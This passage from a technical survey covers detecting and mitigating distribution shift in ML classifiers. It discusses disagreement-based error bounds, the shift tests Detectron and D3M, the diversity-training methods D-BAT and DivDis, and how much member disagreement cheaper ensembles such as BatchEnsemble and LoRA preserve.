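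1. Treat the true labels as the output of a perfect classifier. The deployed model's error rate is its disagreement rate with that classifier.
2. The target error then equals the source error plus the discrepancy between the deployed model and the true labels. Nobody can calculate this discrepancy without target labels.
3. Train a critic to make its own discrepancy with the deployed model as large as possible.
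4. Assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. This is plausible because training pushes the critic to contradict the model, while nothing selects the true labels for that purpose.

It follows that

target error ≤ source error + (critic's disagreement on target − critic's disagreement on source)

Suppose the deployed model has a source error of 8%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs. The target error is then at most 8% + 25% − 3% = 30%.

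These rates come from finite samples, so the full bound adds a sampling term:

√[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)]

Here n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails by chance. With 5,000 source examples, 5,000 target examples and δ = 1%, the term is 4.8 percentage points, which raises the bound to 34.8%. With 68 target images, the size of the smallest test sets in the paper, the term is at least 18 points.

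An unrestricted critic would give a useless bound. If it could distinguish source inputs from target inputs, it could agree with the deployed network on every source input and disagree on every target input, so the bound would never be below 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore restrict the critic to a linear layer on top of the deployed network's features or raw outputs.

In the bird task, a critic can expose a shortcut that ordinary ensembles miss. Suppose the deployed network classifies images purely by background, and the share of mismatched images rises from 5% to 50%, so its error does too. A critic that recognises the bird disagrees with the network on 5% of the original images and 50% of the new ones. The bound is therefore 5% + 45% = 50%, which equals the network's actual error on the new images.

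This works only if the network's features contain information about the bird. The success of last-layer retraining suggests that they often do. But if the network relies entirely on the background, its raw outputs reflect only the background. If the mix of backgrounds hasn't changed, a critic that uses those outputs can't pick out the mismatched images, and the bound stays near 5%.

### How often does the bound hold?

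Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on eleven image datasets with many kinds of shift. The table gives the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the estimate, and the average difference between the two. The first row is ATC, the single-network method from the previous section.

| Estimate | True error no higher than estimate | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 30.0% | 6.7 points |
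| Critic on raw outputs, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.3 points |
| Critic on raw outputs | 98.9% | 15.0 points |
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 points |

The reliable versions of the bound are loose. A gap of 15 points is tolerable for checking whether accuracy has collapsed, but not if a fall of five points matters.

Some of the reliability comes from being cautious. The researchers added a constant margin to ATC's error estimates, chosen on the other datasets to cover 95% of cases. With this margin, ATC covered 94.4% of cases at the same average distance of 15.0 points. But when it underestimated the error, it did so by almost 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the critic on raw outputs.

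The table leaves out networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, which make source and target features hard to tell apart. A critic with a large discrepancy would make them easy to tell apart, since one could guess "target" whenever the critic disagreed with the model. In the worked example, guessing this way would be right 61% of the time on an equal mix of source and target data. Training that makes such guesses fail also prevents large discrepancies, even if the error is high. For these networks, the bound from raw outputs held in only 75% of cases, although the looser bound from features held in all of them.

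### Can training find the most disagreement?

Counting disagreements gives a training algorithm no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. Critics therefore train on a smooth loss that stands in for the count. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that two such losses can fail to maximise the discrepancy when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. The two are Rosenfeld and Garg's loss and the one used in Detectron, a test for harmful shifts.

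If an input is half as common in the source data as in the target data, the best critic disagrees with the deployed model on it, because this increases disagreement on the target more than it reduces agreement on the source. But Detectron's loss rewards the critic for spreading its probability evenly over all the classes that the deployed model didn't choose. With ten classes and equal weight on agreement and disagreement, the loss on this input is lowest when the critic gives the deployed model's class a probability of 1/3 and each of the other nine about 7%. The deployed model's class is still the most likely, so the critic agrees with the deployed model.

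With ten classes, Detectron's loss leads to this mistake on inputs up to nine times as common in the target data as in the source data. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the limit is 1.8 times. A critic that disagrees too little makes the error bound too low.

Marchant and colleagues propose a new disagreement loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the deployed model's class. They state that it corrects the problem for any number of classes, but the guarantee seems to have a gap. In the example, the new loss is also lowest at p = 1/3, however the critic divides the other 2/3. If the critic divides it evenly over nine classes, the deployed model's class still has the highest probability, so the critic agrees with the deployed model despite having the lowest possible loss. Counting the critic as disagreeing whenever p is below 1/2 would close this gap.

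The new loss nevertheless worked better in practice, producing the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. In a separate test, the researchers altered half of the target images to make the bound fail, and the new loss produced the largest discrepancy every time.

Their replication also casts some doubt on the bound itself. Rosenfeld and Garg had found that the bound failed no more often than the chosen δ allowed. In the replication, it failed more often than δ allowed when δ was small, with both the old loss and the new one.

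### Detecting a harmful shift from a few inputs

A hospital may want a warning after ten or twenty patients, when the sampling term would make an error bound useless. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, designed Detectron for this purpose. It doesn't estimate the error, but tests whether disagreeing is easier on the new inputs than on familiar ones:

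1. Take N new inputs. Starting from the deployed model, train a critic to fit the original training data and to disagree with the deployed model on the new inputs. Disagreeing on all N counts for less than fitting one more training example.
2. Remove the inputs on which the critic disagrees and train another critic on the rest. Stop after at most five critics and record the share of the N inputs on which any of them disagreed.
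3. Repeat the procedure 100 times with N unseen inputs from the original source. The results form the null distribution, which is the range of disagreement to expect without a shift.
4. Raise an alarm if the new inputs produced more disagreement than 95% of those runs.

The null distribution is needed because a flexible model can learn to disagree on almost any small set of inputs if trained long enough. Training also stops early if accuracy on held-out source data falls by more than 5%.

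A second version of the test compares the entropy of the averaged predictions of the deployed model and the critics. The table shows how often each method detected real shifts using 10, 20 and 50 inputs, with the false alarm rate on unshifted data fixed at 5%.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | Heart disease records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23%, 40%, 74% | 10%, 11%, 13% | 2%, 0%, 32% |
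| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33%, 52%, 68% | 14%, 26%, 82% | 13%, 32%, 64% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 24%, 57%, 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 45%, 88%, 100% |

All three shifts were harmful. Accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on the photographs and from 93% to 81% on the slides. The benefit of a critic is clearest on the slides, where ordinary members hardly disagreed more on those from the new hospital, but critics easily learned to disagree. The heart disease comparison is less direct, because Detectron used decision trees there and the ensembles used neural networks.

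The flaw in Detectron's loss can't have affected the results on the slides or the heart disease records, because both have only two classes. When Marchant and colleagues reran the heart disease test with five levels of severity, their loss raised the AUROC for detecting a shift in a sample of ten patients from 0.82 to 0.91.

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test. A hospital that ran the test every week would expect two or three false alarms a year even if its data never shifted.

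### Monitoring without the training data

Detectron has to train new critics on the original data for every test, which can be slow and, with medical records, may conflict with privacy rules. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid this with a method called D3M. They train the deployed network with a Bayesian last layer, which produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set. Monitoring then works as follows:

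1. For a batch of inputs, draw many alternative sets of predictions from these ranges.
2. Find the set that disagrees most with the network's average prediction, and record its disagreement rate.
3. Compare this rate with the rates from batches of held-out source data, and raise an alarm if it is unusually high.

With 10, 20 and 50 inputs, D3M detected the shift in 40%, 45% and 74% of tests on the photographs and in 89%, 93% and 99% on the slides. On heart disease, the rates were 38%, 25% and 69%, and the results varied widely between runs. The comparison with Detectron favours D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed a false alarm rate of 10%, while the Detectron figures they report match those from the original tests, which allowed 5%.

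D3M could also miss a shortcut that a trained critic would expose. It draws predictions separately for each input, so a set of predictions doesn't have to follow a single rule, and the disagreement may mostly reflect low confidence. A network that confidently relies on the background would produce little disagreement.

### Harmless shifts

A useful alarm should not go off when the data change but the model still works. Rosenfeld and Garg rely on a simple critic to prevent such false alarms. If no linear critic can agree with the model on the source data while disagreeing with it on the target data, the error bound stays low, however different the inputs look.

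Ginsberg and colleagues train critics the same way as the deployed model, so that the critics also tolerate harmless changes. In their example, a network trained on digits rotated by 0 to 80 degrees was about equally accurate from −5 to 85 degrees. It should therefore be hard to train a critic with the same tolerance to disagree with the model on digits rotated a few degrees outside the training range.

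Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a harmless shift in hospital data, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on records from before 2018 and monitored it on records from later half-year periods, and its performance hardly changed. D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on other ages, its performance fell, and every method detected the change.

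But more disagreement doesn't always mean more errors. Suppose the deployed network recognises birds perfectly, and the share of mismatched images again rises from 5% to 50%. A critic that follows the background disagrees with it on 5% of the old images and 50% of the new ones. The bound rises from 0% to 45%, and Detectron would probably raise an alarm, although the network is still right every time. Unlabelled images can't show which of the two rules is correct, but labelling a few of the images on which the network and the critic disagree would.

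Nguyen and colleagues try to rule out such cases with a lemma under which more disagreement is equivalent to more errors if the disagreement rate rises by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε is the error on the original data, and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between the two sources. But disagreement between the two models is one such event, so its probability can rise by at most κ, and the condition can't be met.

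### When the critic can't express the true rule

The opposite failure occurs when the critic is too simple to represent the true rule or any other rule that disagrees with the model as much. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with two classes separated by a curve. Straight-line critics that fitted the training data could not disagree with the model on the shifted data, so the test would miss the shift. Critics with the right kind of curve could disagree on a distant shift but not on a nearby one. More flexible critics could disagree on both, which means more alarms for harmless shifts.

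Rosenfeld and Garg saw the same effect when they gave critics fewer of the directions in which the network's features vary most. The bound first tightened, then fell below the true error for many shifts. Overly restricted critics also took longer to learn to match the model on the source data, which an engineer can observe without target labels and treat as a sign that the bound may be too low.

No critic can help when the relation between input and label changes. Suppose a hospital adopts a new diagnostic standard that reverses the labels of 20% of its images, all of which the model used to classify correctly. The model's error rises from 8% to 28%. The images are the same as before, so a critic disagrees equally often on old and new ones, and the bound stays at 8% plus the sampling term. Detectron and D3M would raise alarms only at their usual false-alarm rates. Detecting the change would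 require labels made under the new standard.

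## Can models be made to rely on different features?

A critic that disagrees with the deployed model may have learned the better rule. In the bird task, a critic that recognises the bird also classifies the mismatched images correctly. An engineer could add such a critic to the ensemble as a second member, or use it instead of the deployed model.

Two methods from 2022 train ensemble members to fit the labelled data but make different predictions on unlabelled data from the new setting, where competing rules give different predictions more often than on the training images.

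### Penalising agreement

*Agree to Disagree* introduced a method called D-BAT. With two classes, it works as follows:

1. Train the first network in the usual way.
2. Train a second network on the same labelled images, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled images from the new setting.
3. To add more members, repeat step 2 with a penalty for agreeing with any earlier network.

The second network minimises

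cross-entropy on labelled images + α · (average of A(x) over unlabelled images)

where α sets the strength of the penalty and

A(x) = −log[p₁(water) p₂(land) + p₁(land) p₂(water)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for "waterbird" and "landbird". The expression in brackets is the chance that the networks' answers would differ if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

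Suppose one of the unlabelled images shows a waterbird in a forest, and the first network, which relies on the background, gives "landbird" a probability of 0.95. If the second network does the same, the bracket is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 and the penalty is 2.35. If the second network relies on the bird and gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95, the bracket is 0.905 and the penalty is 0.10. Both rules fit the labelled images about equally well, so the penalty favours a second network that relies on the bird, even though the new image has no label.

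The second network could also avoid the penalty by reversing the background rule and calling every forest bird a waterbird. The labelled images normally prevent this, because the reversed rule gets most of them wrong. But if the new images differ in some other way, such as lighting, a network could follow the background rule on the labelled images and reverse it on the new ones. *Agree to Disagree* notes that the method fails when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning a new feature. Larger networks learned such rules more easily and needed a weaker penalty. The best α ranged from 1 to one millionth.

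The table compares D-BAT with ordinary training, using ensembles of two networks and unlabelled images from the test distribution. In the first row, each image joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a car or truck. The digit always matches the vehicle in training but not in the test, where the vehicle alone determines the correct label.

| Test accuracy | Ordinary network | Best D-BAT member | Ordinary ensemble | D-BAT ensemble |
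|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | – | – |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | 85.8% | 87.5% |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.9% | 91.9% |
| Household objects (Office-Home) | 50.4% | 51.1% | 52.0% | 52.7% |

The Waterbirds figures are average accuracy, so they don't show the worst group's accuracy. D-BAT also needed more labels than its loss uses, because the researchers used labelled validation images to set α and pick the better member. On Waterbirds, those images had the same even mix of backgrounds as the test set.

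The method can work with unlabelled images from a third source, but less well. With slides from a hospital other than the test hospital, the best member scored 88.8%. On the digit-and-vehicle task, the best member scored 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed things like frogs and cats instead of vehicles.

D-BAT also made ensembles less confident on unfamiliar objects. The researchers trained ensembles of four models on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on CIFAR-100 photographs. Ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen class a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. The D-BAT ensembles were slightly less accurate on familiar classes, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

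### Making predictions independent

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) present DivDis, a method that tries to make the members' predictions statistically independent. They argue against training members to disagree, because a model that reverses the background rule disagrees with the original on every image but still uses the same feature.

DivDis trains a single network with several output heads, which share all the earlier layers but make separate predictions. Each head has to fit the labelled data. A penalty then measures the mutual information between each pair of heads on unlabelled images from the new setting:

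I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where p(a, b) is the share of those images on which one head answers a and the other answers b. (The base of the logarithm only changes the units.) The penalty is zero when one head's answer is no help in predicting the other's.

If the unlabelled set contains the four combinations of bird and background equally often, a head that classifies by bird and a head that classifies by background produce each pair of answers on 25% of the images, so their mutual information I is 0. Two background heads produce only two of the four pairs, each on half the images, so I = 1 bit. I is also 1 bit for a background head paired with a head that always gives the opposite answer.

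A head could also become independent of the others by predicting the same label for every image. An optional third term in the loss prevents this by keeping each head's distribution of predicted labels close to an expected distribution.

DivDis then ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree, has a person label the top few (16 in most experiments), and keeps only the head that is most accurate on them.

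Lee and colleagues tested this on the strict version of Waterbirds, which has no mismatched training images. An ordinary ensemble of two reached 34.8% worst-group accuracy. Using the labelled images to pick its better member raised that only to 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4%. The extra labels therefore explain little of the gain, because neither ordinary member had learned the bird rule well. With four labels, DivDis did better than retraining the last layer of an ordinary network on 128 labelled target images.

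Of the standard datasets, DivDis did well on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of JTT, which gives more weight to images that a first network misclassified. The researchers tuned each method's settings either for worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, or for average accuracy, which requires only ordinary labels.

| Method | Waterbirds, group labels | Waterbirds, ordinary labels | CelebA, group labels | CelebA, ordinary labels |
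|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

DivDis depends much less on group labels for tuning. In further tests, hyperparameters that worked well on held-out images from the original source also tended to work well on the worst group, so tuning may not need any labels from the new setting.

### The mix of unlabelled images

*Agree to Disagree* in turn argues that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, because it treats two models that always disagree as no more diverse than two identical ones. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that disagreement and mutual information are each the right measure for a different kind of unlabelled data.

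The spurious ratio r is the share of images on which the shortcut, the background rule, gives the correct label. The bird rule is always correct, so it agrees with the background rule on a share r of the images. D-BAT looks for a second model that never agrees with the first, so the bird rule qualifies only if r = 0. DivDis looks for one that agrees no more often than chance. With two equally common classes, that means agreeing on half the images, which the bird rule does only if r = 0.5.

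For the bird task, the table gives the penalty on a member that recognises the bird when the other member follows the background. The D-BAT column is for members that are both 95% confident, and the DivDis column is for members that are both fully confident.

| Background matches the bird on | D-BAT penalty | DivDis penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of unlabelled images | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.19 |
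| 50% | 1.23 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 2.24 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 2.35 | 1.00 |

A second member that used the background rule would score 2.35 and 1.00 in every row. At 50%, the bird rule therefore still scores better under D-BAT than a copy of the background rule, but the reversed background rule scores better than both. Whether the second network learns the reversed rule depends on how strongly the labelled images count against it.

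Benoit and colleagues prove the result for points in a square, where the true rule separates left from right and the shortcut separates top from bottom. The labelled points lie in two opposite corners, where the rules agree, and the models can only draw straight lines through the centre. If all the unlabelled points lie in the other two corners (r = 0), D-BAT finds the true vertical line. DivDis finds a diagonal, because it seeks disagreement with the shortcut on half the unlabelled points and the vertical line would disagree on all of them. If the unlabelled points fill all four corners evenly (r = 0.5), DivDis finds the vertical line and D-BAT reverses the shortcut, which misclassifies every labelled point. The proof assumes the models are fully confident, so a single agreement makes the D-BAT penalty infinite, but trained classifiers with a large α behaved similarly.

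On the digit-and-vehicle images, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the ratio differed from the one at which each method works best, and adjusting α didn't fix this. The effect was much smaller on a version of CelebA in which gender fully predicts hair colour in training. With r at 0, 0.5 and 1, D-BAT's average accuracy was 84.6%, 82.8% and 74.6%. A version of DivDis that trains its heads one after the other scored 84.8%, 86.1% and 73.2%. Both did far worse at r = 1 because the two rules agree on every unlabelled image there, so no measure of disagreement can separate them.

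An engineer usually doesn't know r for a new batch of images. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating it and mixing the two penalties accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable ratio. Either would require some knowledge of the shortcut. Lee and colleagues used such knowledge when they applied DivDis to chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, where a chest drain can serve as a shortcut. They chose the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain. For patients without a drain, the AUROC rose modestly, from 0.717 to 0.737.

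### Pretraining and architecture

Models can differ from each other without any of them being accurate. If four unlabelled images all show waterbirds, seven models could each call at least two of them landbirds, with any two models agreeing on at most two images. The group would be very diverse, but no model would be more than 50% accurate. Benoit and colleagues prove that, in general, almost twice as many models as there are unlabelled images can differ this much without any of them exceeding 50% accuracy. In practice, D-BAT and DivDis usually train only two models, so they depend on the network already tending to learn useful rules.

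This tendency varies a lot with pretraining and architecture. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the strict version of Waterbirds for D-BAT's second network and DivDis's best head. A vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network and pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
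| ResNet-50, ImageNet without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |

The best choice for one dataset was not the best for another. On Office-Home, the vision transformer in the last row was the most accurate network with each method. D-BAT raised its accuracy from 75.9% with ordinary training to 79.2%, but the best DivDis head reached only 70.7%.

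Which network works best with D-BAT also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 task with two shortcuts, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn first and another that a ResNet-18 does. They kept the labelled images the same and changed only which shortcut the unlabelled images contradicted. When it was the first, D-BAT reached 89.2% with the simple network and 56.7% with the ResNet. When it was the second, D-BAT reached 55.4% with the simple network and 77.0% with the ResNet. An engineer therefore can't judge whether unlabelled data suits D-BAT without knowing which shortcut the first network will learn.

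Training more members didn't make up for a poor choice of network. Using up to five members instead of two brought no meaningful improvement, and DivDis got worse with 64 heads. More heads did help in Lee and colleagues' test on images made of four pictures, each of which alone predicted the label in training. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on the house-number picture from 66.5% to 75.1%. On the hardest picture, a CIFAR-10 photograph, it rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, which is barely better than guessing.

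### Finding the good member

Benoit and colleagues assume that someone always picks the best ensemble member, so their figures show what is possible with perfect selection. Held-out data from the original source can't guide the choice, because the members fit it about equally well. The disagreement between members can't guide it either, because it is the same whichever member is right.

A few labels from the new setting can settle the matter. If a person labels images at random, Lee and colleagues prove that the best of N heads wins with probability at least 1 − δ after

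m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best. Suppose a background head is wrong on half the images and a bird head is never wrong. For 95% certainty, 36 labels are enough. If the error rates differed by only 10 points, the formula would require almost 900.

Choosing the better head takes far fewer labels when the labelled images are ones on which the heads disagree. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right on each such image, so if one head is always right, a single label identifies it. One label was also enough in practice on the digit-and-vehicle task.

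Another option is to check which parts of an image each head relies on. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, to training images from the same task. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose the right head without new labels. This would be harder if the shortcut were part of the object itself, such as its texture.

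Averaging avoids having to choose a member, but a member that relies on the background can outweigh the good one if it is more confident, as in the pairing of a standard and a robust model. D-BAT shows a milder version of this. Its best member beat the two-member average on Waterbirds and on the tissue slides. On the slides, the gap was 2.9 points when the unlabelled data came from a different hospital. On Office-Home, where neither member was clearly better, the average beat the best member.

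No method of selection helps if every member has learned a bad rule. This was nearly true of the ordinary ensemble on the strict version of Waterbirds, so picking its better member gained only 1.2 points.

### Many small classifiers on one network

A more recent method keeps all its members and averages them. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, train one network normally, freeze it, and replace its last layer with an ensemble of small classifiers. Each classifier has one prototype per class, which is a point in the space of the network's features. It predicts the class whose prototype is closest to the image:

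p(y|x) = exp(−D(x, y)) / Σₖ exp(−D(x, k))

where D(x, y) is the scaled distance from the image's features to the prototype of class y. If the distances to "waterbird" and "landbird" are 0.5 and 1.5, the probability of "waterbird" is 0.73.

The classifiers are trained one after another, each on its own random, class-balanced sample of validation images. The different samples help make the classifiers differ, as does a penalty that discourages prototypes of the same class from pointing in similar directions. On Waterbirds, different prototypes for "landbird" ended up near different kinds of images, such as birds on land and birds over water. The aim is to give each group some prototypes that suit it without labelling the groups.

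To and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA, chest X-rays and online comments, and reported that it often beat the previous best worst-group accuracy. The method needs no unlabelled images from the new setting, but it trains on labelled validation data. In the standard Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so this set contains much more evidence against the background rule than the training set does. Retraining a single last layer on balanced data alone greatly raises worst-group accuracy, so some of the gain probably comes from the validation images rather than the diversity.

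The penalty may also produce less diversity than intended. As written, it shrinks when the prototypes get shorter, but the distance depends only on their direction, so a classifier could reduce its penalty without changing any of its predictions. The random samples would then be the main source of diversity.

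## Do cheaper ensembles preserve disagreement?

An ordinary ensemble of M networks needs M times the storage of a single network, and M times the compute for training and prediction. Researchers have proposed less demanding substitutes whose members share most of their weights, part of their training, or a pretrained network. For example, To and colleagues put many small classifiers on one frozen network, which takes much less compute than training many networks.

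The more the members share, the more alike they are likely to be. You can't tell from accuracy how much disagreement is lost, because an ensemble that needs less compute can classify images as well as one that needs more, even though its members disagree far less.

Most of these methods reduce training or storage requirements but not computation at prediction time. According to *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, four separate ResNet-50 networks have 94.1 million parameters, while a four-member BatchEnsemble, one of these methods, has 23.6 million. Both need about four times as much computation per image as a single network.

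### Sharing most of the weights

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout makes an ensemble from one network by running it several times, each time with a different random set of units switched off. The members therefore share all their weights.

BatchEnsemble instead gives each member i its own version of a layer's weight matrix W:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

All members share W, while rᵢ and sᵢ are short lists of numbers that belong to member i. The symbol ∘ stands for multiplying matching entries. Each layer then works as follows:

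1. Multiply the layer's inputs by the numbers in sᵢ.
2. Apply the shared weights W.
3. Multiply the layer's outputs by the numbers in rᵢ.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights. BatchEnsemble needs 1 million shared weights and 8,000 member-specific ones, but this sharing restricts how members can differ. For example, a member can double every weight attached to one input, but it can't double a single weight and leave the rest unchanged.

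*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) proves that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings available to separate networks. The ensemble's members could still behave differently, since a small set of weight settings can contain very different functions. The researchers therefore trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured disagreement on clean images and on the most severely corrupted ones, using the usual entropy-based score.

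| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Disagreement, clean | Disagreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | – | – |
| MC dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.037 | 0.176 |

On the corrupted images, MC dropout was as accurate as the deep ensemble but had half as much disagreement. BatchEnsemble had less than a twentieth as much and was no more accurate than a single network.

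All three methods' scores rose four- or fivefold on the corrupted images, so even BatchEnsemble's low scores might serve as a warning. Zamyatin and colleagues also tested how well each method distinguishes photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC was 0.92 for the deep ensemble and between 0.88 and 0.89 for the other three methods, including a single network. A single network has no disagreement, so this test can't have used disagreement alone, and it doesn't show whether BatchEnsemble's small disagreements rank inputs well.

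The researchers trained small four-member ensembles on handwritten digits to check whether the members differ. Any two BatchEnsemble members chose the same class for almost every image, including shifted and unfamiliar ones, and their weights were nearly identical. Members of the deep ensemble disagreed substantially and had very different weights.

The original BatchEnsemble paper reported stronger results with wider, deeper networks trained for several times as long. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of that gain came from the larger networks. Network size does seem to matter. *Controllable Diversity* reports that with a very wide network, BatchEnsemble reached 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a single network reached 80.3%. With a ResNet-50, BatchEnsemble reached 66.6% and a single network 78.3%. Neither comparison included a measure of disagreement between the members of a large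 BatchEnsemble.

### Sharing a training history

A snapshot ensemble consists of M copies of one network, saved at different points in a single training run. Training the ensemble takes no more compute than training one network, but engineers still have to store and run M full models (Farag, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026, *ST-LoRA*). Snapshots also disagree less than separately trained networks do, only about 40% as much in Fort and colleagues' test on images of house numbers.

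Late branching shares only the first part of training:

1. Train one network for part of the planned run.
2. Make M copies of it.
3. Train each copy on the remaining data in a different order, updating all its weights.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement this loses in their small language models. They compared the spread of branched pairs, meaning the loss that pooling the two models removes, with the spread of pairs trained separately from the start. If the models share a fraction f of their training, then

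share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 · f^0.445

Because the exponent is below 1, the earliest shared training reduces disagreement the most. The table applies the formula and also lists 4f/5, the share of training computation that branching saves in an ensemble of five.

| Training shared | Spread lost | Training saved with five members |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 31% | 8% |
| 50% | 63% | 40% |
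| 90% | 82% | 72% |

Training fewer separate networks can be a better way to save the same amount of compute than sharing training between branches. Five branches that share half their training take as much compute to train as three separate networks. An ensemble of M separate networks has 1 − 1/M of the spread of an infinitely large one, so three networks have 67%. If every pair of branches keeps 37% of the normal spread, the five branches have 0.8 × 37%, or about 30%. The three separate networks would have more than twice the spread, and would need less storage and less compute to run.

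The formula is only approximate. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested shared fractions from 0.5% to 62.5%, so the figure for 90% is an extrapolation. The formula must fail when models share all their training, because the models would then be identical and it still predicts 14% of the spread. Each model size also had only one original run and one separately trained comparison.

Larger models may lose less of their disagreement when they share training. On held-out text from the training source, pairs of models that shared 62.5% of their training kept 25% of the normal spread at 2.7 million parameters and 38% at 170 million. It is unclear how much large language models would lose.

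### Sharing a pretrained network

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains about 590,000 weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so training adjusts only about 12,000 numbers. A LoRA ensemble repeats this for each member:

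1. Freeze the pretrained model.
2. Give each member its own A, with random values, and its own B, filled with zeros. All members then start with the same predictions.
3. Train each member's A and B separately.
4. Run every input through the model once per member, and average the predictions.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of LoRA members from a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through training and compared them with full-parameter branches from the same checkpoint. The LoRA pairs had a quarter to a half of the branches' spread. On held-out text from the training source, they had 9% to 18% of the spread of separately trained models. Increasing the rank improved the members' predictions but didn't consistently increase their spread. Even pooled, two LoRA members predicted text less well than one full-parameter continuation.

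This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of low rank, because the LoRA members also used a different optimiser setup. The researchers chose the LoRA learning rate on the smallest model and didn't adjust it for larger ones.

Other studies report better results for LoRA, but against a weaker baseline. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) found that LoRA members disagreed significantly more than the members of an "explicit ensemble". Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that this ensemble consisted of fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, not separately pretrained models. Its members stayed close to the weights they started from.

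*Controllable Diversity* made a similar comparison with vision transformers, starting every method from the same checkpoint. LoRA ensembles detected clearly unfamiliar images better than fully fine-tuned ensembles, with an AUROC of 0.857 versus 0.816 with CIFAR-100 and 0.918 versus 0.902 with ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, however, the LoRA ensembles were less accurate and worse calibrated. Farag and colleagues used a different weak baseline, full-parameter snapshots from a single run. They found that LoRA snapshots, also from a single run, were competitive with this baseline on images of crops.

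The baseline doesn't fully explain why results differ. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues and *LoRA-Ensemble* both compared LoRA with full-parameter training from a shared starting point, but LoRA members disagreed less than full copies in the first study and more in the second. The amount of further training may explain the difference. The language models in the first study went through more than a third of their total training after branching, which gave the full copies time to move apart, whereas fine-tuning changed the full copies in *LoRA-Ensemble* only slightly.

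A shared network also limits what the members can disagree about. *Controllable Diversity* introduces an ensemble whose members share all of a network's main weights but have different output layers and scale each feature by different amounts. When the network is pretrained, members can weight its existing features differently but can't learn new ones. The paper therefore predicts that the ensemble will be well calibrated on corrupted images, which the network can still represent, but will be poor at detecting objects the network can't represent.

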